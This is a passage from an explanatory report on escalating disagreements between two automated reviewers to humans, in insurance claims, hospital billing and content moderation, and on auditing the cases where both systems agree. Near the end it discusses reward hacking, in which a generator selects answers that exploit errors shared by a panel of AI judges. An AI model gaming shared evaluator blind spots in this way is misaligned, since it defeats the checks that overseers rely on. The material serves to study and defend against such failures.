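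If the tool prompts a doctor to attach a missing document, everyone gains. But a doctor who requests 12 sessions because 12 will be approved also produces no denial and no appeal, even if the patient needed 18. Similarly, in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, discussion turned nearly all disagreements into agreements, many of them wrong. A fall in appeals is therefore weak evidence of better decisions unless someone also records what the doctor first intended to request.

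### Denials that nobody appeals

The latest full counts are for 2024. Those for prior authorization come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and those for bills from in-network providers come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

| | Medicare Advantage requests | Marketplace claims |
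|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million | 451 million |
| Denied | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 85 million (19%) |
| Appealed to the insurer | about 470,000 (11.5% of denials) | 262,982 (0.3% of denials) |
| Reversed | about 380,000 (80.7% of appeals) | about 97,000 (37% of appeals) |

(For the Marketplace, KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appeals, but its counts imply 63%. The government withholds very small numbers, which may explain the difference. The Medicare Advantage figures include partial denials and partial reversals.)

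The 80.7% reversal rate on appeal can't simply be applied to the roughly 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that went unappealed, because doctors and patients presumably appeal their strongest cases. This is verification bias again, with the appeal as the definitive test. KFF also notes that a reversal may only mean that the original request lacked a document. Even so, if only slightly more than one in ten of the unappealed denials would have been overturned on appeal, they contain more wrongful denials than all the appeals corrected.

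Marketplace patients appealed about one in 320 of the 85 million denials, and at least 5,881 cases went on to an outside reviewer. Most of the denials may well have been correct. Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024* quotes a statement from the insurers' trade group AHIP that attributes the vast majority to faulty or duplicate claims and to treatments that are unproven, unsafe or not covered. The public data cannot show whether this is true, because the largest category of reasons, at 36%, is "other".

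Figures for 2025 are less informative because insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appealed denials may have received no appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the percentages that large insurers now have to publish for non-urgent requests. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) and 43% in the Marketplace.

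The health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers reconsider denials more carefully because an outsider automatically checks the ones they uphold. The higher rate in Medicare Advantage therefore does not necessarily mean that its first decisions are worse.

The hospital's AI does not fully represent the patient's interests. A hospital has most reason to contest the denials that cost it the most money, which may not be the ones that harm patients most. It may not contest a small bill if another round of paperwork would cost too much, and the patient may then have to pay or go without treatment. Many patients don't know they can continue the appeal themselves. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of Marketplace enrollees knew they could take a denial to an outside reviewer. AI tools that write appeals for patients could help, because patients are otherwise left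 out of the exchange.

### Inflated bills that both sides let through

An insurer has less reason to resist inflated bills when someone else pays them. Most American workers with coverage through their job are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays for the care and typically hires an insurer to process the claims. Even an insurer that pays from its own funds can raise premiums the next year. A patient who owes a percentage of the bill pays more right away. Neither employers nor patients have their own system checking the bill. An inflated bill can go through without collusion between the two sides, because the hospital gains from it and the company processing it may lose little.

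Both systems can also misapply a coding rule in the same way. For most hospital stays, insurers pay a set amount that depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group, a category based mainly on diagnosis and treatment. A secondary diagnosis can move the stay into a higher-paying group. Suppose the hospital's tool adds "acute post-haemorrhagic anaemia" (anaemia caused by blood loss) whenever a new mother's blood count is low. If the insurer's tool checks the chart only for a low count, it will approve all these bills, including those for women who do not meet the clinical definition.

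There seem to be no published counts of how often this happens, but one audit found bills of this kind. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, includes one insurer's account of a hospital system that coded this anaemia in 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. The insurer audited some of the cases and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. That percentage can't be generalised to other hospitals, because the insurer chose an extreme hospital system, used its own specialist and did not publish the number of cases.

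The insurer knew where to look because researchers had compared totals across hospitals. A bill for one anaemic mother looks ordinary, and two systems that examine one bill at a time could approve thousands of such bills without a dispute. A random audit of paid claims might also have found the pattern.

A shared misreading can hurt patients too. If both systems wrongly treat a service as not covered, the hospital may bill the patient directly instead of submitting a claim. The insurer then has no denial on record, and the patient may not realise there was anything to appeal.

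### Do AI billing tools raise costs?

Insurers and hospitals argued about this throughout 2026. In March, Wennberg and colleagues published an analysis of hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. They classed a stay as complex if its payment group indicated complications or other illnesses, then compared actual spending with what the insurers would have spent if the share of complex stays had not changed.

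Suppose a simple stay costs $10,000 and a complex one $15,000. If the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50% to 55%, spending rises from $12.5 million to $12.75 million, and the method attributes the extra $250,000 to coding. It would do the same if the patients had really become sicker. Wennberg and colleagues therefore also checked whether treatment had increased along with diagnoses, by comparing blood transfusions with anaemia diagnoses in maternity stays.

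| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coded, hospitals with fast growth in this code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion given, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia coded, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion given, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rates relatively flat, though at the fast-growing hospitals they rose by half while the diagnosis tripled. They estimate that inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024 and that coding accounted for about a fifth of the rise. HFMA (2026) reports the accompanying estimates of extra spending, $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

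In a second study, released in September, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association calculated that more intensive billing for hospital stays had cost its member companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Reuters). Secondary conditions accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, for example, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025.

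The makers of the billing tools reply that these correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The American Hospital Association, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), also points to an ageing population, the move of simpler cases out of hospitals and changes in coding rules. It also accuses insurers of "downcoding", in which automated systems cut the payment for a claim without anyone reading the medical record.

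The anaemia figures give both sides some support. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the other hospitals' rate, so the first half of their increase brought them level, as expected if they had been under-documenting, and the second half took them well above the others. Even at the other hospitals, transfusions were only about a seventh as common as the diagnosis, so a diagnosis without a transfusion is not necessarily wrong. But an ageing population is a poor explanation for a threefold rise among new mothers, and new coding rules should have affected all the hospitals.

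The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker. Digital Health Insights points out that the March study does not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. Wennberg and colleagues themselves cite research showing that coding became more intensive between 2012 and 2019, before these tools were common.

A before-and-after comparison at one hospital system gives more direct evidence. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that after the system introduced an AI scribe, established-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7% and 5%, and revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month. Those figures come from a report on the returns from one vendor's product and do not show whether the new codes were more accurate. The tools probably raise spending, but the insurers' totals are a poor guide to how much of the increase comes from AI or from false diagnoses.

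Some of the extra cost may involve no error. If a patient has the recorded condition, the bill is correct and a human reviewer would approve it. But when every hospital starts recording conditions it used to leave out, total spending rises without any change in care. Reviewing individual bills cannot fix this, and most of the workshop's participants favoured adjusting prices instead. Some insurers have responded with broad payment cuts, which can hurt providers that never bought the tools. These providers are disproportionately small, rural and independent, and are another group that neither side's AI represents.

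### Clinicians and medical-necessity denials

Several laws require human review because of the type of decision, whether or not anyone disputes it. Typically, a clinician has to make or approve any refusal on the ground that a treatment is medically unnecessary. KFF and Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, describe the main rules:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
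|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | In force | A health professional reviews medical-necessity denials |
| Medicaid managed care | In force | A person with suitable expertise decides to deny a service |
| Illinois | In force | A clinical peer makes medical-necessity denials |
| Maryland | New reporting rule since June | Insurers report denials every quarter and whether AI was involved |
| Indiana | Since July | A professional reads the record before an insurer downcodes on AI advice alone |
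| Alabama | Since October | AI used in prior authorization must take account of the patient's own history |
| Georgia, Utah | From January 2027 | A clinician approves or makes denials |

A law California enacted in 2024 requires a qualified practitioner to review these decisions, according to Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker*. Washington passed a law in March 2026 that lets only licensed or qualified professionals deny prior authorization requests.

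These rules can catch a wrongful denial that no one would have appealed. If every Medicare Advantage denial in 2024 had been based on medical necessity, professionals would have reviewed 4.1 million cases, nearly nine times the number appealed. But insurers reversed four fifths of the appealed denials that year, when the requirement was already in force. Missing documents may explain many of the reversals, but many denials still needed correcting after the first review.

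A person may sign off on an AI's decision without reviewing it much. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen require a human sign-off but don't specify how much review is enough (*Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*). He expects people to become lazy and approve whatever the computer suggests.

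Many denials also fall outside the state laws. Medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons Marketplace insurers gave for denying in-network claims, and the laws do not necessarily cover administrative denials. They also generally do not protect workers in self-funded plans, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules. Those plans must give members a "full and fair" review, but the government has not explained what this means when AI does the review. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override many state AI laws.

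The largest gap in human review is wrongful approvals. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, and the rules on denials do not require a person to read any of those requests. An unnecessary operation can therefore go ahead if a doctor requests it and the insurer's AI approves it. Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", which leaves open the possibility that it grants approvals.

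The homeowner's insurer could use a similar rule, with an adjuster deciding every claim that at least one system refuses. When the only answers are "pay" and "refuse", this covers all 1,152 disputes from the earlier example plus the claims that both systems refuse. Suppose both systems refuse 1,800 claims, including half of the 324 false agreements. The queue then grows to 2,952 claims, and if the adjusters are always right, 162 errors remain, all of them wrongful payments. Reviewing every claim on which at least one system returns "pay" would catch those errors, but adjusters would have to read 8,200 claims.

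Laws that require a clinician to make each refusal do not cover property claims, such as one for a kitchen floor. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the national association of insurance regulators. The bulletin applies to property and motor insurance as well as health. According to KFF, it tells insurers to adopt policies and controls for their AI and lets regulators ask about the results, which is much looser than requiring a person to make each refusal.

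Indiana's law is unusual because it also covers providers. Since July 2026, it has required the provider or a billing professional to review any claim the provider prepares with AI before it is submitted. A person therefore reviews inflated bills that the insurer's system would have paid, although that person works for the party that profits from them.

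## Content moderation with two automated reviewers

Like the homeowner's insurer, a social media platform chooses and runs both of its automated reviewers, but it has far more cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 1.14 billion posts from the social network Bluesky over ten months of 2025. Moderators can read only a tiny share of that many posts.

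### From classifier to appeal

Suppose someone posts a video of a street fight with the caption "he had it coming". On a platform with two automated reviewers, the post might go through these steps:

1. A classifier, trained on earlier moderation decisions, estimates the chance that the post breaks a rule. If the chance is low, the post stays up unless somebody reports it.
2. If the chance is high, a language model reads the post and the rules and gives a second opinion.
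3. If both systems find a violation, the platform removes the post. If they differ, a human moderator may decide.
4. The platform notifies the author of the removal, and the author can appeal.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it had started using language models for a second opinion on some content before enforcing its rules, in order to reduce wrongful removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and the company now requires several layers of review before some removals. Meta also uses language models to take posts out of human review queues when a model is highly confident that they break no rule.

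In the sequence above, the second model reads only what the classifier has already flagged. It can prevent a wrongful removal, but it never receives a harmful post that the classifier scored as harmless. Disagreement-only escalation would require both systems to read every post.

Meta discloses little about when a disagreement reaches a person. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives reports to law enforcement and final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts as its specific examples of human decisions. It says people will also handle the most "nuanced, complex, and high-stakes" decisions, but it gives no figure for how often two automated systems disagree and no rule for what happens when they do.

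People are also doing less of the work. AI handled half of Meta's content review by June 2026, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In Meta's tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. But employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because average results can improve while results in smaller languages get worse.

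### A second opinion on Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues' data allow a rough test of what would happen if both systems read every post. They compared Bluesky's own moderation service, which combines automated and human labels, with general-purpose models that read text and images and were given Bluesky's policy. Two of the researchers judged each of 4,000 posts against the same policy, and a third settled disagreements.

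The researchers judged 27 posts unsafe in a random sample of 1,000. Bluesky's service had labelled about three of these and none of the safe posts. Based on the published rates, Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 posts, 18 of them unsafe. If Gemini's flags included Bluesky's three, the two systems disagreed on about 30 posts, half of them unsafe. A moderator who read only these 30 and made no mistakes would find 15 of the 24 unsafe posts that Bluesky had missed, and the other nine would stay up.

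That is a good result for reading only 3% of the posts, although the counts are small. Across the whole network, 3% would be more than 100,000 posts a day. The cost of reading that many may explain why a platform would ask for second opinions only on posts its classifier has flagged.

The second model does much less to prevent wrongful labels. Majumdar and colleagues also examined 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and judged 163 of them safe. By the published rates, each of the four leading models (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6) flagged roughly two thirds to three quarters of those 163. In the random sample, Gemini flagged only about 15 of 973 safe posts. When Bluesky's service labelled a safe post, the second model was therefore likely to flag it too.

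A second opinion before enforcement, like the one Meta announced, would have stopped only a quarter to a third of these wrongful labels. The estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of posts from nine categories and some of the 163 may be borderline. Still, the result suggests that a platform should test its second reviewer on the first one's actual mistakes, since accuracy on ordinary posts is a poor guide to how many of those mistakes it will catch.

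The newer models also resemble each other. On the labelled posts, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.78 on a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. When Majumdar and colleagues asked the two models to cite the policy rules behind their decisions, 40% of the 177 rules were not cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post in the sample, but both models may have overlooked others.

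### Slang, dialect and missing context

*LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested the escalation rule on 171 Korean comments, chosen because understanding them depended on knowing Korean history, attitudes or internet humour. Three copies of GPT-4o judged whether each comment was offensive, using background notes from a web search. They agreed on 143 comments, which no person reviewed, and were wrong on 31 of these. The other 28 went to three graduate students from Indonesia and Germany, whose majority vote was right on 21, leaving 38 errors in total.

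Park and colleagues also compared groups of three reviewers from different companies:

| Three reviewers | Average accuracy | Share on which all agreed | Accuracy when all agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 73% | 82% | 74% |
| One of each | 72% | 78% | 72% |

If three reviewers were each right 72% of the time and made independent errors, they would all agree on about 40% of comments and be right on 94% of those. In the mixed group, however, unanimous answers were no more accurate than the average single answer. These models are old and the comments were unusually hard, so current systems should do much better on ordinary posts. But when a post depends on local knowledge that both models lack, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

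Supplying the missing knowledge helped more than mixing the models. In a small test on 12 comments, the background notes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to 92% and the accuracy of non-Korean readers from 22% to 61%. The readers needed the notes because they had some of the same gaps in knowledge as the models. For example, both participants in Park and colleagues' earlier test marked a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive. Koreans generally would not, because the phrase refers to people who served the colonial government. If a platform sends disputed posts to moderators from another culture, they may therefore repeat the models' mistakes.

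New slang causes a similar problem. If drug sellers adopted a code word last week, it is probably missing from both systems' training data, and both will take it literally. Meta (2026) reports that its newer systems can adapt to changing code words, emoji meanings and slang, in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues reply in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They co-chair the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and urge the company to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would be more useful than the 98% figure, because a system can cover a language and still moderate it badly.

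Two systems can also share a tendency to flag too much. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human labels on TikTok comments with labels from several set-ups of a GPT model and a Qwen model. On comments about border control, every set-up flagged more than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. According to the paper, words about borders often appear in hostile comments, so the models react to those words whatever the commenter's position. This over-flagging had a negligible effect on overall accuracy, so a platform that monitored only the average would miss it. On topics full of metaphors, the GPT and Qwen models differed even with the same instructions, so a second model could have exposed some errors there.

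Dialect can have the same effect as vocabulary. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were written by African Americans or in African American English. The human labels in the datasets already had this bias. A second classifier trained on the same labels would probably wrongly remove the same posts.

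A language model trained on different data might disagree more often, but a platform would have to measure this for each dialect. According to *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report by the European civil-society organisation ECNL, most platforms adapt existing foundation models instead of developing their own, so choices made in training one model affect moderation on many platforms.

Sometimes a post doesn't contain enough information for any reviewer to judge it. "See you at school tomorrow" may be friendly or a threat, depending on the messages before it. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models each post without the conversation or any linked pages, and acknowledge that this matters particularly for rude replies. As with the insurer's misleading invoice, giving one reviewer more context, here the whole conversation, would help more than using a better second model.

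### When people disagree about the right answer

Measuring false agreement requires a ground truth, and in moderation people may not agree on one. Two members of Majumdar's team independently chose the better decision for the posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 differed. Their agreement was only 0.27 on Cohen's κ, another measure that is 0 at chance and 1 for complete agreement. Where one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the two researchers agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time. An adjudicator's error rate means little for such posts, since a different moderator might reasonably reverse the decision.

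A platform might still want people to make these decisions, if it could find the posts. Disagreement between models helps to find them, to some extent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with human labellers on a range of texts. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. The models' average agreement with a human labeller was about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed, and 0.66 where those two disagreed.

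Disagreement among AI reviewers is far from a complete match for disagreement among people. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy voted to keep or remove each of 1,000 comments that several people had already rated for hate speech. The correlation between how evenly the copies split and how much people disagreed was 0.34, so the split accounted for only about 12% of the variation in human disagreement.

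Wawer and Chudziak then took the copies' written reasons into account. Human disagreement in the table runs from 0 to 1:

| Votes of the five copies | Their reasons | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four agreed | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four agreed | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Three against two | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Three against two | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

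Escalating every three-to-two split would send 762 of the 1,000 comments to moderators, saving them little work. It would also miss the 41 comments on which the copies mostly agreed for similar reasons while people were fairly divided.

Wawer and Chudziak suggest giving priority to comments on which the copies reason similarly but reach different decisions. One such comment accused unnamed people of "destroying everything we built". The copies instructed to focus on harm and community norms voted to remove it, and those instructed to focus on free expression and law voted to keep it. The method lost its advantage over simpler measures when all five copies had the same instructions, so the useful disagreement came from the different instructions. A platform could give its two reviewers different instructions too, if it can handle a longer queue.

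How much ideological differences reduce agreement between models depends on the material. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models political personas and measured their agreement. With a large Llama model, agreement (κ) on one collection of abusive content was 0.56 between personas of similar ideology and 0.39 between personas of different ideologies. On another collection, the figures were closer, at 0.77 and 0.70.

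Without such instructions, models may agree with one another far more than with experts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), models compared replies to hateful posts. OLMo 2 agreed with Llama 3.3 about which reply was more coherent (κ = 0.76) much more than it agreed with the experts (κ = 0.21). The pattern was weaker when models scored each reply separately. OLMo 2 then agreed more with another model than with the experts in only 50 of 124 comparisons. This was partly because many models gave every reply the same score, which counts as zero agreement.

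Training models to reason may not help them recognise contested posts. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason towards checkable answers were significantly worse at predicting human disagreement where people's judgments varied most. Such training rewards a single correct answer, so it prepares models poorly for questions that don't have one.

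### Wrongful removals and missed posts

A user whose post is wrongly removed usually learns of the removal and has a reason to appeal. When a platform wrongly leaves up a threat or a scam, it notifies no one, because neither system flagged the post. The mistake is then corrected only if someone sees the post, recognises the harm and reports it. The people who see a coded drug advertisement may be the seller's customers, who don't want to report it. Wrong insurance denials also go uncorrected if no one appeals, but the patient at least receives a refusal.

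Since January 2025, Meta has relied more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. In the first quarter of that year, the share of violating content that Meta acted on before anyone reported it fell in a range of policy areas. If the classifier misses a harmful post, a user reports it, and a language model then wrongly removes it from the human queue, both systems have passed the post and no person reviews it despite the report.

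Appeals and restorations fell in the same quarter. The drop may reflect fewer wrongful removals, as Meta intended, but it provides no evidence about harmful posts that stayed up. A platform that trained both reviewers mainly on successful appeals would teach them to leave more posts up, since the training data would contain many wrongful removals and few missed violations.

An appeal does not necessarily reach a person either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. Meta's stated policy is that people make the final decision on these appeals. Both can be true if automated steps settle many appeals before the final stage, but checking this would require Meta to publish how many appeals a person reads.

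### Estimating missed posts from what people view

Platforms measure the two kinds of mistake separately. For wrongful removals, Meta reports enforcement precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts this at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

An earlier figure sounds much better, mainly because it is a share of all posts, most of which Meta never tried to remove. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. The total was hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

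To measure missed posts, platforms estimate prevalence, the share of all content views that are of content that breaks a rule. They draw a random sample of views, have reviewers label the content, and calculate the share of views in the sample that are of violating content. The sample can include posts that both automated reviewers passed and nobody reported, so it provides evidence about cases on which the two agreed, which appeals and disputes do not.

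In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content that broke Facebook's rules made up 0.20–0.21% of content views on the platform, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the increase to real-world events. At that rate, someone who saw 500 posts a day would see about one violating post a day on average, although some people see many and others almost none.

Those 20 views cannot be converted into a number of false agreements, because they could come from 20 obscure posts or from one popular video. A video that Facebook removed after an hour still counts for the views it received in that hour. A threat that only its target saw adds just one view, however serious it was.

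An average over all views can also hide a problem in a language with few views. If a language accounts for 1% of views and 2% of those views are of violent content, ten times the overall rate, they add only 0.02 percentage points to that rate. A platform has to sample the language separately to learn whether its two reviewers fail in it.

The estimate also depends on the people or systems that label the sample. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes this to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. If so, the earlier figures were probably too low, and the rise is little evidence that users saw more of this content.

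In March 2026, Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, which could make the check less independent. If the AI that labels the sample misreads the same slang as the two reviewers, it will count missed posts as harmless, and prevalence will look lower than it is. Facebook's prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The improvement may well be real, but a labeller that makes the same mistakes as the enforcement system could produce a similar fall. Having people who know the language relabel part of the sample, without seeing the AI's labels, would help to show whether the improvement is real.

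These figures do not cover some harms. In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) wrote that it could not provide prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for bullying and harassment. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes a project that measured the prevalence of misinformation on six large platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. Outside researchers such as Science Feedback see less of what users view than a platform does, but their labels do not depend on the platform's own systems.

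## Checking the cases on which the systems agree

To find out how many agreed claims are wrong, an insurer needs information from outside the two systems. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for AI judges that give numerical scores. In a simplified version of their model, each score is the truth plus an error:

score of A = truth + error of A

score of B = truth + error of B

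Now take any number h, add it to the truth and subtract it from both errors:

score of A = (truth + h) + (error of A − h)

score of B = (truth + h) + (error of B − h)

Both scores and the difference between them are the same as before. In the earlier example of an old price list, estimates of $2,850 and $2,750 for the same repair could each be off by $50, or both could be about $600 too low, and they would differ by $100 either way. Since h can vary from claim to claim, collecting more estimates from the same systems doesn't help. Two systems that give yes/no answers can likewise both return "pay" whether or not the claim should be paid.

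The proof leaves two ways to estimate how many agreements are false. One is to assume something about the errors, such as that they are independent. In the earlier example, that assumption gave an estimate of 37 false agreements when there were 324. The other way is to compare the answers with an outside reference, such as a human reviewer who establishes the facts.

### References with errors of their own

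A reference that is sometimes wrong can make shared errors look more common than they are. Suppose the insurer's reviewers check all 8,848 agreed claims, recognise 90% of the 324 wrong answers, and overturn 2% of the 8,524 right ones. They would report about 462 errors, but about 170 of those answers were right. Afrin and Shihab prove the equivalent for scores. If the reference is $100 too high on a claim, both systems appear $100 too low, which looks exactly like a shared error.

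Their remedy is a second reference whose errors are independent of the first's. For each claim, the insurer multiplies a system's apparent error against one reference by its apparent error against the other, then averages the products over many claims. The references' errors cancel out on average, leaving the system's errors. Two AI models are unlikely to be good enough references for this. When Afrin and Shihab used models from two families, the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the answers.

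A reference that makes the same mistakes as the systems is a worse problem, because it hides their errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) derives a way to estimate how far a reference shares the judges' errors. The method requires at least two judges and two references, and it assumes that a single factor accounts for everything the judges' errors have in common. If all the judges and references share a bias to the same degree, the method treats the bias as truth. Sunkavalli tried it on a panel of human raters and a panel of models from six providers. Both failed a preliminary test of the assumption, so the method has no valid application to real data yet.

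The insurer could easily end up with such a reference. In the earlier example of misleading invoices, both systems wrongly accepted 81 claims because the plumber's invoice gave a false date. A reviewer who reads the same invoices would probably accept most of these claims too, and the audit would record the systems' decisions as correct. For at least some of the audited claims, the reviewer has to phone the plumber or visit the house.

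### Random audits

An audit sample is the most direct check, and it requires no access to the systems' inner workings. In the insurer's example, the systems are wrong on 324 of the 8,848 claims on which they agree, or 3.7%. If reviewers establish the right answer to 300 of these claims drawn at random, they will find about 11 errors on average. Finding 11 would put the true error rate between about 1.8% and 6.5%, or roughly 160 to 570 false agreements, with 95% confidence.

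That range is wide, but it excludes the estimate of 37 that the insurer got from the disputes by assuming the two systems' errors were independent. The audit also supplies the one number missing from the adjudications, which is the number of shared errors. The adjudications showed that A alone was wrong on 676 claims and B alone on 476. Adding about 324 shared errors to each gives error rates of about 10% for A and 8% for B, and a coverage of about 59.5%. Given the uncertainty in the audit, coverage could be from about 45% to 75%.

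If the 300 audits turn up no errors, the insurer can calculate the highest error rate r that would still produce such a result 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^300 = 0.05, so r ≈ 1%

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of audits. Finding no wrong answers would still be compatible with about 88 among the agreed claims. But with the true rate at 3.7%, the chance of finding none is only about 1 in 70,000.

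The precision depends almost entirely on the number of audits, so 300 audits would give an insurer with a million agreed claims about the same precision. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many audits. A random sample can contain mistakes that nobody at the company has thought of, unlike planted errors, whose kind and number the insurer chooses.

The insurer has to repeat the audit, because people may learn which claims get through. Afrin and Shihab study an extreme form of this, in which a generator produces K answers and keeps the one that a panel of judges scores highest. The more answers it tries, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest because of an error the judges share. Under their assumptions, and leaving aside any constant bias, the panel can overstate the winner's quality by an average of up to √(2 ln K) times the typical size of the panel's error,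 or about 2.6 times for 32 answers. If a repair firm similarly kept rewording its invoices until both systems accepted them, last year's audit would understate the number of errors.

### Rare and expensive errors

A random sample is poor at finding rare errors, even costly ones. Suppose ten of the 324 false agreements are fraudulent fire claims of $500,000 each, and the other 314 average $4,000. The ten cost the insurer $5 million, about four times as much as the rest combined. A random sample of 300 agreed claims has about a 71% chance of missing all ten.

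Stratified sampling helps if the insurer can tell in advance where such errors are likely to be. The insurer divides the agreed claims into groups and audits some more heavily. Say 200 agreed claims are for more than $100,000 and the ten frauds are among them. If the insurer audits 100 of these and 200 of the other 8,648, it will find five of the frauds on average, and the chance of missing all ten is less than one in a thousand.

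To estimate the total, the insurer has to scale up each group separately:

estimated errors in a group = claims in the group × errors found ÷ claims audited

Five errors in 100 large claims imply ten among the 200, and seven in 200 smaller claims imply about 303 among the 8,648, for a total of 313. Treating the 12 errors as if they came from one random sample of 300 would give 354, because large claims are overrepresented in the sample. The estimate for smaller claims is also less precise than before because it now uses 200 audits.

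Stratified sampling does little for severe errors scattered among claims that look ordinary.

### Dividing 1,500 reviews

Audits leave reviewers less time for disputes. Suppose the insurer can afford 1,500 reviews, the reviewers are always right, and B's answer stands on any claim that nobody reviews. Without any reviews, 800 errors would remain.

| Disputed claims reviewed | Agreed claims audited | Errors corrected | Errors left |
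|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 (all) | 348 | 489 | 311 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 431 | 369 |
| 750 | 750 | 337 | 463 |
| 0 | 1,500 | 55 | 745 |

B is wrong on 41% of the disputed claims and 3.7% of the agreed ones, so a review of a disputed claim is about 11 times as likely to correct an error. This is a strong argument for escalating only disagreements. Even if reviewers decide 20% of disputes wrongly, 100 reviews of disputed claims remove a net 21 or so errors, still almost six times as many as 100 error-free audits of agreed claims.

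With this budget, the insurer should therefore review every dispute and spend the remaining 348 reviews on audits. The table understates the value of those audits because it includes only the errors that reviewers correct themselves. Suppose 60 of the 324 false agreements occur because both systems treat corrosion as harmless. A random sample of 348 agreed claims has a 91% chance of containing at least one of the 60. A reviewer who recognises the mistake can then search the other agreed claims for the word "corrosion" and have the vendors fix the systems.

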